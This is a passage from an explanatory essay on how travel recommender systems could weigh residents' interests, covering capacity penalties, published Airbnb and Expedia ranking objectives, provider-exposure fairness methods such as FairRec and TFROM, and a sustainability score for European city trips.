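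A shadow price inside a ranking may also be easier to act on, because tourists don't have to notice it; they only have to choose from near the top of the list. *Calculating Cost Distributions of a Multiservice Loss System* (2021), which deals with telecommunications, points out that congestion prices reduce demand only if users notice them, and that business users probably won't cut back even then. However, a shadow price doesn't affect tourists who ignore the list.

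Setting a tax requires an estimate of the harm per visit, which then determines the number of visitors, whereas setting a cap requires the number first, and the price follows from it. Suppose each visit to the old town harms residents by the equivalent of 0.22, however many people come. Then the best available result is 900 visitors on the holiday weekend, and a cap of 600 would be a mistake because tourists would lose another 82.5 units while residents would be spared only 66.

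A cap makes more sense where harm rises sharply at some threshold, such as when a sewage works overflows or a path starts to erode. Noise and rents probably rise more gradually, so a penalty in the objective suits them better. Most old towns will have both kinds of problem.

A practical advantage of prices is that many companies sending tourists to the same place could all respond to them without revealing anything about their customers. *Joint Network-and-Server Congestion in Multi-Source Traffic Allocation* (2026) uses such prices in computer networks. Each server computes a congestion price from its total load, and each source of traffic divides up its requests using the published prices and its own data. A city could in principle publish a price for each neighbourhood and day, and every booking site could deduct it from its own scores.

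### The Pareto frontier

The 400 tourists sent to the valley, out of 1,000, lost 50 units in total because the system picked the people who minded least. A random 400 would have lost 110 on average, and the 400 keenest on the old town would have lost 170. The old town is equally full in all three cases, but only the selection with the smallest loss is on the Pareto frontier, the set of options where no party can gain without another losing.

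Travellers lose steadily more with each step along the frontier. The first 200 people to go to the valley lose 15 units in total, and the last 200 lose 95. The mathematics doesn't determine where to stop, because that depends on how much we choose to count residents' interests.

Figures from Airbnb show what a frontier can look like in practice, though the second party there is not a resident. Some Airbnb listings allow guests to book instantly, while others require the host's approval, which leads to delays and rejections. *A Smart Instant Book Filter Model based on Dual-Objective Optimization* (Hou, Fan and Duan, 2026) describes a system that decides during a search whether to show only instant listings. It aims to maximise instant bookings without reducing total bookings. The software starts from thresholds chosen by experts, changes one at random, tests the result on 10,000 simulated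 searches, and repeats this until predicted bookings drop. The team then ran A/B tests on real users to compare the resulting thresholds with six sets chosen by experts.

| Thresholds | Instant bookings | All bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Expert set 1 | +11% | −0.90% |
| Expert set 2 | +3.5% | −0.80% |
| Expert set 3 | +26% | −1.60% |
| Expert set 4 | +21% | −1.60% |
| Expert set 5 | +15% | −1.30% |
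| Expert set 6 | +6.1% | −0.17% |
| Found by the software | +8.2% | 0.00% |

Sets 2 and 6 are off the frontier because the software's thresholds did better on both measures. Set 4 is also off it because set 3 produced more instant bookings for the same loss. The other four are defensible, depending on how much a lost booking matters. Airbnb deployed the software's thresholds, the only ones that met the constraint.

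The table also shows a weakness of weighted sums. Sets 1 and 5 are on the frontier, but a weighted sum would never select them, because either set 3 or the software's thresholds would have had the highest score whatever weight Airbnb had put on total bookings. A constraint such as "lose no more than 1 per cent of bookings" would select set 1. Hou and colleagues report these percentages without margins of error, so the smaller differences could be noise.

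### During training or afterwards

Engineers can add such a term while they train the model or when they re-rank its output. Christakopoulou, Kawale and Banerjee (2017), in *Recommendation under Capacity Constraints*, chose training. They start with a standard model that predicts ratings or visits, and add a penalty for overfilled places:

loss = (1 − α) × prediction error + α × (1/N) × Σⱼ log(1 + exp(vⱼ − cⱼ))

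N is the number of places, cⱼ is the capacity of place j, and vⱼ is its expected number of visitors. To get vⱼ, the model takes each user's predicted interest in the place, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by the probability that this user follows recommendations at all, and adds up the results for all users. (The full loss also has a standard term that keeps the model from fitting its data too closely.)

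The logarithm is practically zero for a place with 300 fewer visitors than its capacity, and 300 for a place with 300 too many. Each extra visitor therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty while there is plenty of room, and about one unit once the place is clearly too full. This works like a shadow price that switches on near capacity, but it never rises above one unit per visitor, so the model will still overfill a place that is popular enough. Christakopoulou and colleagues tested the method on film ratings and on check-ins from Foursquare and a similar app, Gowalla, with capacities they had set themselves. Varying α let them trade accuracy against overfilling.

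Re-ranking is easier to add to an existing system than a change to the training labels, and the operator can adjust it within minutes when a cruise ship docks. But it may reduce accuracy more. Airbnb's engineers compared the two methods in a simulation, aiming to place more listings with high guest ratings near the top (Tang, He and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-objective Learning to Rank by Model Distillation*). Adding a bonus for these listings to the finished scores lowered a standard measure of ranking accuracy by 0.5 per cent. Putting the bonus into the training labels, tuned to promote about as many of these listings, lowered it by only 0.1 per cent. Changing the labels might also preserve more accuracy when the bonus is for quiet districts, though guests like high ratings anyway and may not care about quiet districts.

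### Why a full restaurant is a problem for the whole system

Even if each tourist gets the best list for them, the result can be bad when they all follow their lists. In the two-town example, the old town should be at the top of every list. *Interactive Recommendations for Optimal Allocations in Markets with Constraints* (2022) gives a similar example of a restaurant that most people love. A naive recommender sends too many people there, and many leave dissatisfied. A rule that considers one user at a time cannot prevent this, because whether the restaurant is full depends on what the system has recommended to everyone else.

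*FAST* (Wu, Cao and Xu, 2020) handles capacity across all users. It first converts a venue's capacity into a number of recommendations by dividing the places available by the share of people who turn up after seeing the recommendation. If the old town has room for 600 people and 10 per cent follow the advice, the system can recommend it to 6,000. An error in that share changes the number of visitors proportionally, so if 15 per cent follow the advice instead, 900 people come.

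The next problem is who gets the recommendation. A system that maximises total predicted satisfaction may disappoint the same people every time, so Wu and colleagues keep a running account for each user. It covers only the top few venues on the user's original list, since people rarely look further down. For each of these venues, the user's balance is

(the user's rate − the average rate) / the average rate

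where the rate is how often the venue has actually appeared in the recommendations. Someone who has seen a popular restaurant in 30 per cent of rounds, when the average for those who wanted it is 50 per cent, has a balance of −0.4 for that restaurant. The program adds up the balances, finds the user with the lowest total, and gives that person the best venue on their list that still has room. It then updates the accounts and repeats, until it has tried every user's top venues or run out of places.

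Wu and colleagues tested this on Yelp reviews from Phoenix (11,252 users and 3,774 businesses) and Toronto (8,867 users and 3,505 businesses), with 50 rounds of recommendations and five venues per user. Recommendation quality was 7 per cent lower than with a method that only maximised quality, but nearly 20 per cent higher than when places were given out at random. Differences in treatment between users shrank almost to zero. Quality was measured by predicted ratings for the venues that stayed on the list, so the test doesn't show how many people would have gone to each restaurant.

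The accounts suit residents who eat out every week better than tourists, because the system has no later round in which to compensate a family that visits Palma once in ten years. The fairness also covers only diners. A seat limit protects people inside the restaurant, and a city might need a lower one to protect people living above it.

For one-off visitors, giving places to the people who value them most matters more. If the system recommended the old town to everyone until it was full, the first 600 of the 1,500 arrivals would get in, whatever their preferences. The 900 turned away would lose 247.5 units on average, compared with 157.5 under the right shadow price. But the system has to set that price early in the day, before it knows how many people are coming.

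Merinov, Massimo and Ricci (2022), in *Sustainability Driven Recommender Systems*, try a compromise for a simulated Italian village with 20 sights, each with room for ten people. Tourists arrive one after another, at about 1.4 a minute from six in the morning to six in the evening. For each of them, the system looks for the itinerary with the highest sum of

tourist utility + α × environment utility

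over the sights it includes. Environment utility is highest for an empty sight, falls to zero when the sight is full, and turns negative beyond that. Every arrival therefore changes the scores for the next one. This also deals with the problem of identical tastes, since the simulation has only five types of tourist and everyone of the same type likes the same things. At α = 0.2, environment utility rose a lot and tourist utility fell slightly. At α = 4, the system could keep the sights within capacity. Merinov and colleagues acknowledge that real visitors may not follow the itinerary or may take longer over it than planned.

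*Optimizing Tourist Trip Design for Urban Sustainability* takes a similar approach, planning trips one at a time while tracking queues across the city, and also tests it in simulation. The literature is still small. A 2024 survey by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, *Advancing Sustainability via Recommender Systems*, cites two works on capacity limits in recommending places, one by Merinov and one that presents the method of Christakopoulou and colleagues.

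### Expedia's three-party formula

Travel companies have combined objectives for years. An early published example comes from the booking company Expedia, where Nguyen, Dines and Krasnodebski (2017) wrote *A Multi-Objective Learning to re-Rank Approach to Optimize Online Marketplaces*. They wanted a hotel ranking that served consumers, hotels and Expedia itself:

score = log(u) + α × log(p) + β × log(m/p)

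The consumer's interest is u, the predicted probability of a click or booking. The hotel's interest is its price p. Expedia's interest is m/p, its commission m as a share of the price. If α and β are both 1, the prices cancel out and the score becomes log(u × m), the logarithm of Expedia's expected commission. So a formula can include a term for each party and still maximise one party's income. The hotel's term is also crude, because it favours expensive hotels over cheap ones with empty rooms.

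Nguyen and colleagues kept α fixed and trained a model to choose β for each hotel and search. The model tries to put hotels with high commissions near the top, but pays a penalty for departing from the order that suits the consumer:

penalty = γ × (1 − K)

K compares the two orders pair by pair. It is calculated by subtracting the number of pairs in the opposite order from the number in the same order, then dividing the result by the total number of pairs. If the model swaps the second and third of three hotels, two pairs keep their order and one is reversed, so K is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. A large γ keeps the new list close to the old one.

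The data came from 1.5 million hotel searches in 2016, with about 30 hotels each. Compared with Expedia's usual order, the new ranking scored 16.7 per cent better at placing high-commission hotels near the top and 5.9 per cent worse at placing the hotels that people had clicked or booked. An older method made the same gain on commission but scored 8.7 per cent worse at placing clicked or booked hotels. These scores measure the order of the list, not changes in revenue or bookings. Nguyen and colleagues tested the ranking on the same data they had used for training, which they call a clear weakness, and had yet to run the A/B test.

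### What Airbnb has added to bookings

Airbnb has published more than most travel companies about how it balances objectives. *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (Tan, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that balances guests' and hosts' preferences. Airbnb put the model into four of its products. *Predicting Potential Customer Support Needs and Optimizing Search Ranking* (2025) is about listings likely to lead to customer support requests.

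Tang and colleagues give the most detail. Their primary objective is bookings, and the secondary ones include guest cancellations, host cancellations, host rejections, and the platform's long-term growth. They derive their method by setting an upper limit on the loss for each secondary objective, then turning these constraints into a weighted sum by the same step that produced the shadow price above. In practice, the engineers trained a separate model for each objective and combined the scores using weights from Airbnb's existing system. They then trained a single new model to match both the bookings and the combined scores, with 20 per cent of the weight on the bookings.

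In a three-week A/B test, bookings rose by 0.37 per cent and the secondary measures showed no clear change. The engineers did not calculate the weights from the limits, so only the test could show whether the system stayed within those limits. If travellers' behaviour changed, cancellations might rise under the same weights, just as 900 people entered the old town under λ = 0.18.

*Beyond Pairwise Learning-To-Rank At Airbnb* (Haldar, Zha and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, simpler system that multiplies the penalty for each training example by 1 plus a trip-quality bonus based on the booked listing's reviews. The model therefore learns more from bookings that are likely to please the guest. Bookings that guests did not cancel were 0.61 per cent higher than with separate models for bookings and trip quality, and the average trip rating was 0.03 per cent higher. Airbnb began using the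 model for all searchers in early 2025. The paper treats the question of how to set the weights as out of scope.

The same multiplier could represent neighbours' interests. In the earlier example of two flats, 60 of every 100 guests book the one in the old quarter and 40 book the one in the modern district. If old-quarter bookings counted for only 0.8 in training, the best share for the old-quarter flat would fall from 60 to about 55 per cent. That flat would still rank first for the average guest unless the multiplier were below two thirds, so a small allowance for neighbours might change very little of what people see.

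### Is there a term for residents?

None of these published objectives from Expedia and Airbnb includes residents or environmental limits. *Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018), from Booking.com, describes a marketplace where "guests and accommodation providers are the two distinct stakeholders". Researchers outside the companies define the field more broadly. In the survey *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2022), stakeholders sometimes include "parts of a broader society". In one case in their user study, Balakrishnan and Wörndl re-ranked Airbnb listings to benefit the city. Merinov and colleagues designed their village system as part of an industrial project for an Italian tourism region, but tested it only in simulation.

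Some of Airbnb's secondary objectives might help residents unintentionally. For example, a flat that guests mark down for noise gets a smaller bonus for trip quality. The objective of long-term growth could help or harm residents. A platform that expects cities to restrict holiday lets has a reason to keep residents content. But Tang and colleagues' example of growth is showing more new listings, which could push rents up if it encourages owners to turn more flats into holiday lets.

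A deployed system could still contain an unpublished term for residents. Tang and colleagues withhold their weights to protect business data, and they also withhold one ad-hoc business objective that Airbnb uses. A simple term for residents looks technically easy to add. The bonus that Tang and colleagues tested for high guest ratings needed only a threshold and an amount, and a deduction for flats in a crowded quarter would need a map and an amount.

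## How do methods that guarantee exposure to providers work?

Expedia's and Airbnb's published objectives have no term for residents, but a large body of research covers fairness to hosts, restaurants, airlines and other providers. Most of it concerns exposure, the attention an item receives because of its position in recommendation lists. Exposure matters to hosts because guests can't book a flat they never see. If dividing exposure more fairly among hosts also spread tourists over more of the city, residents might benefit even if nobody measured their interests.

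Suppose 100 tourists each see a list of three flats, and 20 hosts offer one flat each. The recommender then has 300 places on these lists to divide among the hosts, and researchers disagree about how many each should get.

### What counts as a fair share

The simplest rule is equal exposure, which gives each host 15 showings. Under this rule, any gap in showings between hosts is unfair, even if guests much prefer one flat to another. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) uses this rule by default, so every provider has the same chance of exposure.

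In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) argue that exposure should be proportional to quality. If one flat suits a search twice as well as another, it should get twice the attention. They consider it unfair for a small difference in quality to lead to a large difference in attention, as when two almost equally good flats rank first and tenth. Since nobody can observe quality directly, they use relevance, the system's own score for how well an item fits the search. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) notes that some versions of the rule use the size of a provider's catalogue instead.

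Guaranteeing a minimum is less strict than requiring equal exposure. In *FairRec*, Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020) compare the guarantee to a minimum wage because every provider gets a minimum amount of exposure and inequality above that level is acceptable. They worry that strictly equal exposure would make recommendations worse and give providers less reason to improve.

The choice between exposure in proportion to relevance and a guaranteed minimum depends partly on how far we trust the relevance scores. Biswas, Patro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* that these scores can contain popularity bias. If they do, proportional exposure would preserve the inequality that the rule should correct. A guaranteed minimum avoids this problem, but it also shows guests flats that they have good reasons to avoid.

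Counting showings treats every position on a list alike, although people look mostly at the top. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *TFROM*, therefore weight each showing by its position r:

exposure = Σ 1 / log₂(r + 1)

The sum covers all the lists that include the item. First place counts as 1, second as 0.63 and third as 0.5. The tourists' 100 lists therefore provide 213 units of exposure, or 10.7 per host. A host would need about 11 showings to reach that share if always listed first, or about 21 if always listed third.

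These weights are only rough estimates of attention. Fifth place still gets a weight of 0.39, although Wu, Cao and colleagues cite research finding that users largely ignore it. Biega and colleagues instead halve the weight with each position, so fifth place gets a sixteenth of the weight of first.

### FairRec step by step

FairRec works with the scores of any existing recommender and counts every position equally. With m users, k items per list and n providers, the largest minimum that a system could promise to every provider is

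maximin share = ⌊m × k / n⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For the 100 tourists and 20 hosts, this is 15. The operator can also choose a lower minimum by multiplying m × k / n by a number α between 0 and 1 before rounding.

In a simple example, three tourists, Ana, Ben and Cem, each get a list of two flats out of four. All three like flat 1 best, then flats 2, 3 and 4. An ordinary recommender would show everyone flats 1 and 2, and nobody would see the others. Six showings divided among four flats is 1.5 each, which rounds down to a maximin share of 1.

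In the first phase, FairRec makes one copy of each flat, and the tourists take turns getting their favourite among the remaining copies. Ana gets flat 1, Ben flat 2 and Cem flat 3, and then Ana gets flat 4. Every flat has now met the minimum, but Ben and Cem have only one flat each. In the second phase, FairRec removes the limit on copies, and the tourists with short lists take turns again. Ben and Cem both get flat 1.

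Ana ends up with flats 1 and 4, Ben with 1 and 2, and Cem with 1 and 3. Ana would rather have Ben's list, but she would prefer her own if flat 1 were removed from his. FairRec guarantees that any user's envy of another would end if one item were removed from the other's list, a property known as envy-freeness up to one item. Taking turns keeps envy small because nobody gets a second pick before everyone has had a first.

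Some providers can get less than the full maximin share, because the first phase stops early if the only copies left are of flats that the next tourist already has. At most k providers fall short, and every provider still gets at least one showing as long as the minimum is not zero.

### What FairRec did to businesses in New York

Patro and colleagues tested FairRec on Google reviews from New York, covering 11,172 users and 855 businesses in and around Manhattan, and on listening data from the music site Last.fm. With ordinary lists of 20, the less visible half of the New York businesses got only 5 per cent of the exposure. A simpler score, a business's average rating divided by its distance from the user, gave them 32 per cent. Distance probably helped because the users were in different parts of the city, so it would help less if all the tourists stayed in the same old quarter.

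FairRec made exposure much more equal but lowered the total relevance of users' lists, measured by the original recommender's predictions. Patro and colleagues show this drop only in graphs, but describe FairRec as "almost at par" with ordinary recommendations. Showing everyone the least exposed businesses also made exposure equal, but lowered relevance far more.

The comparison with a minimum wage is misleading when α is 1, because exposure becomes almost equal. In New York, the maximin share was 261 showings per business. Guaranteeing that share in the first phase took up 223,155 of the 223,440 places in the lists, which left only 285 for users' free choice. The average business lost up to 20 per cent of its showings, with any gain counted as a loss of zero. But the most visible half had started with 95 per cent of all exposure, so together they must have lost nearly half their showings.

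Users may have lost so little because predicted scores for decent restaurants differ only slightly, so swapping one for another barely changes the total. A diner who wanted a particular restaurant might notice the swap more than you would expect from the score.

A lower α lets recommendations follow users' preferences more closely. Biswas and colleagues found that as α rose, exposure became more equal and previously popular businesses lost more of it. An α between 0.5 and 0.7 made exposure about as equal as filling half of each list at random. They also developed FairRecPlus, which swaps items between users to improve their lists and keeps the same guarantees, but takes longer to run.

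The guaranteed minimum can also be zero. The Last.fm dataset had 17,632 artists and 1,892 listeners, so lists of fewer than ten artists did not have enough places to show every artist once. A travel platform with many flats and few off-season searches would have the same problem.

### Taking turns over many searches

A single list can rarely give exposure in proportion to quality, because attention usually falls faster down the list than quality does. Biega and colleagues therefore balance the two over many lists, which they call amortised fairness. For each item i, they add up the attention it has received, Aᵢ, and its relevance, Rᵢ, both as shares of the total for each list:

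unfairness = Σᵢ |Aᵢ − Rᵢ|

Suppose two flats have relevance of 0.51 and 0.49, and guests look only at the top result. If the more relevant flat always comes first, after 100 searches it has received 100 units of attention instead of 51, and the other has received 0 instead of 49. The two gaps of 49 add up to an unfairness of 98. Unfairness would be zero if the more relevant flat came first 51 times and the other 49 times.

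Future searches are unknown, so the program reorders each list to reduce the unfairness accumulated so far, while keeping the list's quality at or above a chosen minimum. *What's in a Query* (2025) takes a similar approach, comparing total attention with total relevance across different queries.

Biega and colleagues tested their method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong. They used guests' review scores as relevance and repeated the same ranking 20,000 times. Under the ordinary order, unfairness grew with every search. When the method could reorder the list freely and only first place got attention, unfairness fell almost to zero each time all the listings had been in first place. Stricter limits on quality left more unfairness. Fairness was easier to achieve when the method cycled through seven rankings, based on cleanliness, location, value and other ratings, because different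 listings did well in each.

Geneva had 1,728 listings, so a full cycle there took 1,728 searches. Hosts who let their flats only in August might not get a turn before the season ended. Review scores don't account for each guest's dates and budget, so the test is better evidence that the balancing works than of how much it would disadvantage guests.

### A ceiling for providers or a minimum for tourists

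TFROM caps each provider's exposure at a target. In one version, the target is proportional to the number of items the provider offers, and in another, to the total predicted ratings of those items. TFROM fills first place on every user's list, then second place, and so on. For each place, it picks the user's favourite remaining item whose provider would not exceed its target. If no item qualifies, it leaves a gap and fills it later with an item from the provider with the least exposure. It also changes the order in which users get their items, to spread the loss in quality among them.

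Wu, Cao and colleagues tested TFROM on flight bookings between Shanghai and Seoul from the travel company Ctrip. The data covered 3,814 customers and 6,006 kinds of ticket, with the airlines as providers. They also used Google reviews from California and clothing reviews from Amazon. The loss in quality was below 10 per cent in most cases, though it was much larger for the version based on ratings when lists were short. FairRec did poorly on fairness between providers in these tests, because it protects each item separately and an airline can have many items.

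An average loss of less than 10 per cent can hide much larger losses for some users. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *FairSort*, therefore guarantee a minimum quality for each list, at 85, 90 or 95 per cent of the original. Their program gives every item a new score:

new score = predicted preference + λ × lift

Lift is positive for providers with less than their fair share of exposure and negative for those with more. Raising λ moves underexposed providers further up the list but never improves the list's quality, as measured by the original scores. The program can therefore find a suitable λ by repeatedly halving a range of values. Each round, it tries the middle value and keeps the upper half if quality is still acceptable and the lower half if not. This took at most 11 rounds in the tests, even with the widest range and smallest step.

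On the Ctrip data, Wu, Feng and colleagues generated 38,140 lists and divided them into nine bands by quality. For the versions based on ratings, all of FairSort's lists were in the top two bands, while 43 per cent of TFROM's were in lower bands. Both methods kept exposure close to the airlines' targets.

This worked less well in California, where each business was a separate provider. Unfairness still grew under both methods, though more slowly than without them. Small hosts with one flat each are more like those businesses than like airlines. A platform may therefore be able to treat airlines fairly with little harm to travellers, but find it much harder to do the same for hosts.

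### Showings that cannot become visits

Minimum exposure is still a standard approach, according to *Equity by Design?* (2026). However, the methods above can recommend a museum that the user cannot reach. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Long-tail More SPACE*, call this "fake exposure". If a rule gave half of all showings to such a museum, those showings would be wasted because they would bring it no visitors.

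Their method, SPACE, changes the training data instead of the finished list. It groups users by where and when they travel, then invents users for less visited venues, drawn from groups that suit each venue. The number of invented users depends on the venue's capacity, which the researchers suggest estimating from its busiest day on record. The recommender then trains on both real and invented users. For an overlooked café, though, the busiest day may reflect past popularity more than the number of seats.

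Zhang and colleagues added SPACE to five recommenders and tested each on check-ins from New York, Tokyo and California. Accuracy in predicting the places people visited next changed by between −1.8 and +55 per cent, with a median gain of about 4 per cent. The median gain on their fairness measures was about 10 per cent.

These are probably the strongest recent results for places. They seem to contradict the idea that fairness reduces quality because the studies measure quality differently. TFROM and FairSort compare the new list with the original, so no change can count as an improvement. SPACE compares both lists with people's later behaviour, so a fairer list can score higher than the original.

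Exposure was still very unequal, however. The Gini coefficient fell only from 0.924 to 0.908 for one recommender and from 0.921 to 0.918 for another. The tests also used old check-ins, so they can't show whether anyone would have visited the newly recommended venues.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that finding the best allocation under limits on travel and capacity is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. But their proof relies on a simplified problem in which each user takes one place at one venue, which is a standard assignment problem that computers can solve efficiently. Capacity limits are therefore less of an obstacle for a travel platform than they suggest.

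### Giving new listings a start

Researchers tested all of these methods on past data or in simulations. Travel companies have tested a narrower kind of help for providers with real users, a temporary boost for new listings. New listings have no bookings or reviews, so a system that learns from behaviour tends to rank them low.

Some properties don't reach the ranking stage. *Serving the Long Tail* (2026) studied a vacation-rental recommender that finds similar properties from users' behaviour. The recommender found no matches for about 3.2 per cent of 1.6 million properties, or roughly 51,000. These were typically new, seasonal or in emerging markets. A language model using their listing data could find matches for all of them. Re-ranking alone would not have helped, because it can only reorder the candidates it receives.

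*Multi-funnel Recommender System for Cold Item Boosting* (Khaili, Kofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a second ranking model built at Booking.com for properties in their first 30 days. It resembles the main model but does not use the property's identity, and it replaces past booking rates and review scores with estimates from similar, older properties. If the second model gives a new property a higher score than the main model does, the property qualifies for a boost. The system then replaces the scores of the best few and sorts the whole list again. The company controls how many properties can get a boost in each search.

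The team tested the boost in two successive live experiments. In the first, half of travellers saw boosted lists, and the share who booked fell by 0.09 per cent, give or take 0.07, or about nine fewer bookings for every 10,000. In the second, half of the new properties were eligible for the boost, and the team measured how many owners stayed on the platform after it ended. The overall result was inconclusive. One important group of owners showed positive signs, but the team would need another experiment to confirm them.

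Even a clear gain in the second experiment would have been hard to interpret, because the boosted properties competed with the other new properties for the same guests. Some of the gain could have come at the expense of those other properties.

*Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search* (2020) reports a boost for new listings. Engineers adjusted it through A/B tests until total bookings were the same as without it, and new listings got 8.5 per cent more first-page showings. The long-term benefit was hard to measure, and the engineers saw little reason to promote new listings where many good listings were already empty. Outside travel, *AliBoost* (2025) found both short-term and lasting gains for new products on Alibaba's shopping platform.

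More exposure does not always lead to sales. Ohashi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Coupon Allocation for Increasing Providers' Sales Experiences in Two-sided Marketplaces*, studied Mercari, a Japanese marketplace where people sell to each other. They argue that extra views may not help a seller who has set the wrong price, and they used discount coupons to help more sellers make at least one sale. A travel platform could similarly count how many hosts get at least one booking.

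As with Airbnb's growth objective, a successful boost for new flats could also push up rents.

### Twenty hosts and one old town

Suppose 15 of the 20 hosts let flats in a crowded old town and the other five in a modern district. Equal exposure gives each host 15 showings, so the old town receives 225 of the 300. In general, equal exposure gives each district a share of showings equal to its share of flats. The rule would reduce pressure on the old town if it had 270 showings before, but increase it if it had 180.

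The other definitions of fairness do not protect the old town either. The table compares them with a cap of 120 showings for the old town.

| Rule | Average per old-town flat | Average per modern-district flat | Old-town total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 15 | 15 | 225 |
| In proportion to ratings (4.8 in the old town, 4.6 in the modern district) | 15.2 | 14.5 | 227 |
| At least 9 each, with the rest going to the old town | 17 | 9 | 255 |
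| At least 9 each, with the rest going to the modern district | 9 | 33 | 135 |
| No more than 120 for the old town | 8 | 36 | 120 |

A guaranteed minimum of 9 showings is incompatible with a cap of 120 for the old town, because the minimum alone requires 135 showings there. The operator has to lower the minimum or raise the cap. Under the cap, two equally good flats get 8 and 36 showings because of where they are. All the definitions of provider fairness above, except a low minimum, would treat this as unfair. One compromise is to set a total for each district and share it equally among the hosts there. The method in *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* steers exposure towards a target set in advance, so it might be able to use such totals. Hosts in the old town would still lose showings to give their neighbours relief.

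The result also depends on who counts as a provider. As Ohashi and colleagues point out, fairness between items is not the same as fairness between providers when some providers list hundreds of items. If one company owned all 15 old-town flats and five residents each owned one in the modern district, equal exposure per owner would give the old town 50 showings instead of 225. But if 15 residents each owned one old-town flat and one company owned the other five flats, the old town would get 281. Equal exposure per owner can therefore reduce crowding in one city and increase it in another.

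Equal exposure per flat also rewards owners who add more flats. If ten more old-town homes became holiday lets, the old town's share would rise from 225 to 250 showings, and each existing flat would be shown less often.

Provider fairness can help residents when the overlooked businesses are in neglected districts. Suppose the old town has five restaurants and a neglected district has 15, and an ordinary recommender gives the old town 240 of the 300 showings. Equal exposure would reduce the old town's share to 75 showings and raise the average restaurant in the neglected district from 4 showings to 15. If one showing in ten led to a meal, about 16 meals would move to the neglected district. That could help keep open a restaurant that residents also use. Venues in such neighbourhoods were the most at risk in the simulation by Weng and colleagues.

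Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument, linking provider fairness to crowded hotspots and growing inequality between regions. Their example lists include more of the less visited venues within each user's reach, but they do not measure visitor numbers or incomes by district.

The argument for guaranteeing exposure is stronger for restaurants than for holiday flats. New customers at a quiet restaurant bring income to the district. Guests in a holiday flat may also spend money nearby, but the flat is no longer available to someone looking for a home.

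## What can be measured for people who leave no clicks?

Somebody has to choose the basis for a cap of 120 showings for the old town. Nobody can observe residents' welfare directly, so engineers need a proxy, something they can measure instead. They might use review counts as a proxy for crowding, and crowding as a proxy for harm to neighbours, losing some information at each step.

### A score for city trips

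Banerjee, Mahmudov and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Sustainable City Trips*, built a score for 200 European cities that depends on the traveller's starting point and month of travel. They call it an S-Fairness Indicator, and a journal published it in 2025. It runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score should mean more harm to society and the environment. Each of its three parts runs from 0 to 1:

score = 100 × (0.281 × travel + 0.334 × popularity + 0.385 × season)

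Each part is itself a weighted sum. Multiplying the weights gives the most points that each ingredient can add.

| Ingredient | Source | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions of the trip | Distance and average emissions per kilometre | 6.1 |
| Travel time | Google, Deutsche Bahn and others | 9.9 |
| Travel cost | Average prices per kilometre | 12.1 |
| Number of attractions | Tripadvisor | 15.7 |
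| Number of reviews and opinions | Tripadvisor | 10.9 |
| Image searches for the city | Google, 2022 | 6.9 |
| Unevenness of arrivals over the year | TourMIS, a database of tourism statistics, 2022 | 17.1 |
| Unevenness of Airbnb prices within the month | Inside Airbnb, 2023 | 21.4 |

The emissions data are fairly solid. Banerjee and colleagues assume 155 grams of greenhouse gases per kilometre for flights under 500 km, 96 for cars and 24 for trains, and add 9 per cent to flight distances for detours. A 450 km trip then causes about 76 kg of emissions by plane, 43 kg by car and 11 kg by train. Their score gives more weight to travel time and cost than to emissions. A trip with the highest emissions gets 6 points if it is also the fastest and cheapest, while one with the lowest emissions gets 22 if it is the slowest and most expensive. Time and cost matter to the traveller, but a slow train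 doesn't harm people at the destination.

TourMIS (2022) instead estimates emissions for all of a city's visitors from the distances to their home countries, the shares who come by air, rail, car or coach, and the average length of stay. Some of those shares come from guest surveys. These estimates would help a city track its total emissions, but an average over all visitors doesn't show whether a particular traveller should take the train.

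### Popularity is not crowding

The popularity part separates cities like London, Paris and Rome from the rest but barely distinguishes among the others. Tripadvisor lists 684 attractions for the average city but 8,999 for the one with the most, so the average city gets less than a tenth of the possible points for attractions. With reviews and image searches included, it gets 2.6 of a possible 33 points for popularity.

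It also doesn't account for a city's size. A large city with hundreds of museums can spread its visitors out, while a small port can be full when two cruise ships dock. The port would still look unpopular because it has few attractions and reviews.

### Barcelona in July

Banerjee and colleagues publish the inputs for the seasonal part in full, so anyone can recalculate it. They measure unevenness with the Gini coefficient. For Barcelona, it is 0.115 for arrivals over the year and 0.008 for Airbnb prices within July:

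season = 0.443 × 0.115 + 0.557 × 0.008 = 0.055

Multiplying by 38.5 gives 2.1 points. In February, the price figure rises to 0.108 and the city gets 4.3 points. By this measure, Barcelona is a better choice in July than in February.

This happens because the Gini coefficient measures how uneven prices are within the month and ignores how high they are. Barcelona's prices hardly vary within July, whereas in February they probably jumped for a few days, perhaps because of a trade fair. A city that was equally crowded every day of the year would score zero. Such steady demand may help hotel staff keep their jobs through the winter, but it would leave residents without a quiet season.

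The seasonal part has the largest weight but little effect on the total score. Across the eight cities and twelve months that Banerjee and colleagues list, it adds between 1.8 points (Madrid in August) and 6.2 (Munich in September), out of a possible 38.5. For trips from Munich in July, the first version of *Modeling Sustainable City Trips* (2024) gives total scores of 19 for Vienna and Berlin, 22 for Brussels, 30 for Madrid, 33 for Barcelona and 39 for Paris. About 2 of Barcelona's 33 points come from the season, and the rest come from travel and popularity.

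The score's weights come from a survey of 200 Europeans who listed travel as a hobby. They rated how much various factors mattered when they chose a trip, including a lower carbon footprint, a less famous city and avoiding the busiest time of year. The score is meant to protect residents, but its weights therefore reflect tourists' priorities. In a second survey, another 200 people saw the scores for the six cities. Thirty per cent agreed that the scores were helpful and 32 per cent disagreed. Neither survey asked people how tourism affected the place where they lived, so we don't know whether a lower score means less harm to residents.

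### Where the locals eat

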